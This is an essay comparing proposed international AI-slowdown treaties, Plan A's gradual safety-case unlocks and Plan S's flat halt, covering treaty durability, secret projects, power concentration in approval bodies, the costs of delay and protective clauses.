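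The trade model also assumes that each side gains by cheating while the other complies. Carlsmith argues that this may be false for AI. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, but the eventual risk is only 10% if both hold back. A country that rushes ahead while its rival holds back would therefore add 40 percentage points of risk, which could easily outweigh the benefit of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do so.

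Governments that believed Carlsmith's numbers would be tempted to exceed the cap much less often, so their treaty could survive with little flexibility. The danger would come from a leader who didn't believe them, and who might see an unlock as a reason to stay in the treaty or as the easiest way to remove the ceiling.

### Plan A or a flat halt

The AI Futures Project calls a flat halt "Plan S", short for shutting it all down. It is sympathetic to Plan S but prefers its own Plan A. In the form of Plan S it likes best, governments would stop all progress for at least three to five years, then let capability rise much more slowly than in Plan A, still reaching superintelligence eventually. Both sides therefore accept some kind of unlock, and disagree mainly about whether to use it in the early years.

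Much depends on how long any deal could last. One of Plan A's authors estimates, with wide uncertainty, a 35–40% chance that a slowdown agreement dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years. If that risk stayed constant, about 60% of such agreements would fail within the ten years that Plan A needs. The author guesses that Plan S would be more fragile, because better AI could supply technology that stabilises the deal, but isn't confident of this.

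Secret projects also limit how long a halt can work. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a project with 1% of the leaders' compute could catch up with a frozen frontier in about four and a half years. He expects research to slow during a pause, which would lengthen this time. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. One commenter on Plan A thinks heavy restrictions on chip supply could often gain 15 to 30 years.

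Supporters of Plan S answer that a simple rule is easier to keep. They say everyone can understand a ban on training new AI until there is strong agreement that it is safe, whereas Plan A requires officials to keep making fine judgements about safety cases while the industry keeps its momentum. One critic says Plan A makes sense only if governments are surprisingly competent, and cites human cloning as something the world has largely refrained from doing. Another thinks the present level of AI capability is a natural place to stop, and that a deal that goes past it would be weaker.

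The two camps also disagree about how useful stronger models would be. If a deal fails after three years, researchers under Plan A will have had help from improving AI throughout, while researchers under Plan S will have had the same time but much less help. Critics reply that the work current AI does well, or soon will, is not what holds alignment research back. They also doubt that dozens of companies would all apply the best safety techniques consistently for years.

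Nate Soares of MIRI is more pessimistic about the research itself. He thinks humans working with AI on alignment would probably reach wrong answers, because the right answer would be to back off from superintelligence built with anything like modern methods. He still sees some hope in attempting Plan A, according to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

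A simple calculation shows how the disagreements interact. Suppose alignment needs ten years of work at today's pace, and stronger models double the pace but bring a 3% annual chance of a fatal mistake. Suppose either kind of deal also has a 9% annual chance of failing, which matches the author's five-year estimate. The table gives the chance that researchers finish before the deal fails or a fatal mistake occurs.

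| Assumption | Flat halt | Gradual rises |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 39% | 54% |
| The deal has only a 2% chance of failing each year | 82% | 78% |
| Stronger models speed up research by only a quarter | 39% | 37% |
| Alignment needs three times as much work | 6% | 15% |

Gradual rises do better when the deal is fragile and stronger models help a lot. Otherwise, a flat halt does slightly better. When alignment is very hard and deals are short-lived, both approaches usually fail. The calculation leaves out two opposing effects. If a deal fails partway through Plan A, researchers have more results, but the world also has more chips.

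The two camps have moved closer in practice, since even the designers of the most detailed unlock route would start with a pause. On 1 December 2026, Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international deal such as Plan A or Plan S. He also cited a recent AI Futures Project post arguing that pacing by safety case is not the right method at present.

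### Stopping and starting again

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, objects to any plan that stops AI development and restarts it later. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026), he called it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. He prefers to control the speed of development by combining, in sequence, limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that developers must pass before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time.

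Leicht had argued in an earlier essay that present conditions are unusually good because few chips are idle, several developers compete, and democracies control the supply chain. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replied that he was treating a pause as a new random draw from possible futures, when its purpose is to buy time to improve this one. Leicht conceded that he hadn't developed the point well and explained that he expects a pause to scare off data-centre investors, so that companies shrink and some chips go to other uses. Other groups would still want advanced AI, now that they know it is possible, and might look for methods that evade inspectors. Development could then restart in government projects that need fewer chips from an international supply chain.

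If he is right, an unlock helps by keeping today's industry in business. Its huge data centres are easy to find, and investors might keep funding companies that had a realistic chance of a certificate. But that industry would also put pressure on the reviewers. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* also asks what people who prefer a later pause would do if they became convinced that only a global pause could make the risk acceptable. An unlock at least partly answers this, because the ceiling stays where it is if nobody passes the test.

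### Who controls the approvals

Carlsmith thinks a route for approving more capable AI could concentrate power. A national regulator can judge competing companies without joining the AI race itself, but no neutral body exists to judge rival states. If a reviewer needed to see the secrets of an American model, and some of its staff were Chinese or secretly worked for China, the US would assume the secrets had leaked. Any secret project could then use them to pass the ceiling sooner.

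The simplest solution is for everyone to share their methods, as Plan A proposes. Carlsmith notes that the leading country would then give up its lead in algorithms, and would still be without it if the deal later collapsed. The competing projects could instead merge into one, but whoever controlled that project might then control the most powerful technology in the world. One country or coalition could also impose the limits on everyone else and approve only its own projects. That would remove the need to show secrets to a rival, but it would concentrate power more than either of the other options.

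A flat halt avoids part of this problem, since nobody has to judge or operate an advanced model, but it would still need strong inspection and enforcement. Carlsmith also points out that unrestrained development could give a few companies or governments enormous power, and that a slowdown could allow time to build better checks. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses, which make powers expire unless governments renew them. A sunset clause would need careful drafting in a treaty that caps by default, because if the ceiling expired along with the reviewers' powers, a government could remove the cap entirely by refusing to renew.

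### Does any ceiling cost too much?

*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* collects reasons why many people would reject both plans. Some think superintelligence is far off, so governments have nothing to slow down. Others expect the market to solve alignment, or regard controls on computing as a step towards authoritarian rule. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to begin. If these critics are right about the technology, a ceiling would impose burdens without any benefit, and an unlock would be useful mainly as a way to escape it.

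Séb Krier, another critic, argues that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the exact opposite is true. Plan A does let governments revise their decisions as they learn, so the objection seems stronger against treaties with fixed numbers. Trial and error is also a poor way to handle errors that can't be corrected afterwards.

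Delay has serious downsides even for people who expect superintelligence soon. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Carlsmith discusses, counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom concludes that they would benefit from a pause of a few years at most, once developers had the most advanced systems they could make safe. He reaches this conclusion even if superintelligence would at first be 99% likely to kill everyone, because the value of waiting depends on how quickly the danger falls.

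Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and accepts a longer delay. But he takes from Bostrom the lesson that reviewers who demand a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts may keep a ceiling in place even when another year of waiting would do more harm than good. A government whose citizens were dying of curable diseases would then have good reason to leave the treaty. An unlock that nobody can pass would therefore give governments about as much reason to quit as a flat halt does.

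### Would the proposed protections work?

The trade model suggests that an unlock should be costly to use, but review is currently cheap. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, which is very little compared with the cost of a frontier training run. A flat fee large enough to matter to the biggest companies would exclude small developers, however careful they were.

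A deposit that applicants lose if reviewers refuse them would target unsafe systems better. With the pass rates in the earlier invented example, developers would lose the deposit 70% of the time with an unsafe system and 10% of the time with a safe one, so the expected cost would be seven times higher for an unsafe system. The deposit would deter only developers with some idea of how safe their systems were. Each refusal would also cost the applicant more, so companies would press reviewers harder for approval. The review body shouldn't keep the money, because it would then profit from refusing.

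A state whose company received a certificate could compensate by switching off an equal amount of computing power elsewhere, much as trade rules may require a country that raises one barrier to lower another. Inspectors could see the shutdown, and it would leave fewer chips available if the treaty collapsed. It wouldn't make the certified model any safer, so it could only supplement the review.

Limits on resubmission reduce the chance that an unsafe system passes by luck because its developer keeps trying. The limits would have to cover a developer's partners and subsidiaries, because a company could otherwise make a trivial change, rename the model and apply through another country. But strict limits remove some of the flexibility that keeps states in the treaty. The state in the earlier example could exceed the cap at a cost of 5. If it could not do so two periods in a row and did not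 plan ahead, it would stay in the treaty for 15 periods on average. That is three times as long as with no clause, but with unlimited use it would never quit.

If the ceiling rises for all parties at once, no company gets an exclusive lead, so the others have less reason to evade the ceiling to catch up. But a wrong decision would do more harm, and companies would have less reason to pay for good evidence, since their competitors would benefit equally from it. The parties could instead give the first successful applicant a short head start, have inspectors monitor its model during that time, and then decide whether to raise the ceiling for everyone. This would give the applicant a reason to produce the evidence, though rival governments might still object to the head start.

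Sharing the benefits of AI may be the most useful of these protections, because it increases what a state loses by quitting without letting anyone above the cap. In the example with no escape clause, increasing that loss from 8 to 9 cuts the share of periods in which the state leaves from 20% to 10%. At a loss of 10, it never leaves. The benefits that Plan A offers other countries would increase their loss from quitting.

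Forethought objects that Plan A would strengthen China. It puts China's share of compute in 2040 at 20%, up from 8% before the deal, while the American share falls to 35%. China would also have nearly all the published algorithms. If the deal then failed and neither side destroyed the other's chips, China would be far better placed to win a race than it is today.

Benefits also give a state a reason to stay in a treaty only if it would lose them by leaving. The other parties can stop a departing state from using AI services or data centres on their territory, but they can't take back algorithms it has already read. Drafters who want shared benefits to discourage departures should therefore rely on continuing access to chips and services, even if the parties publish research for other reasons.
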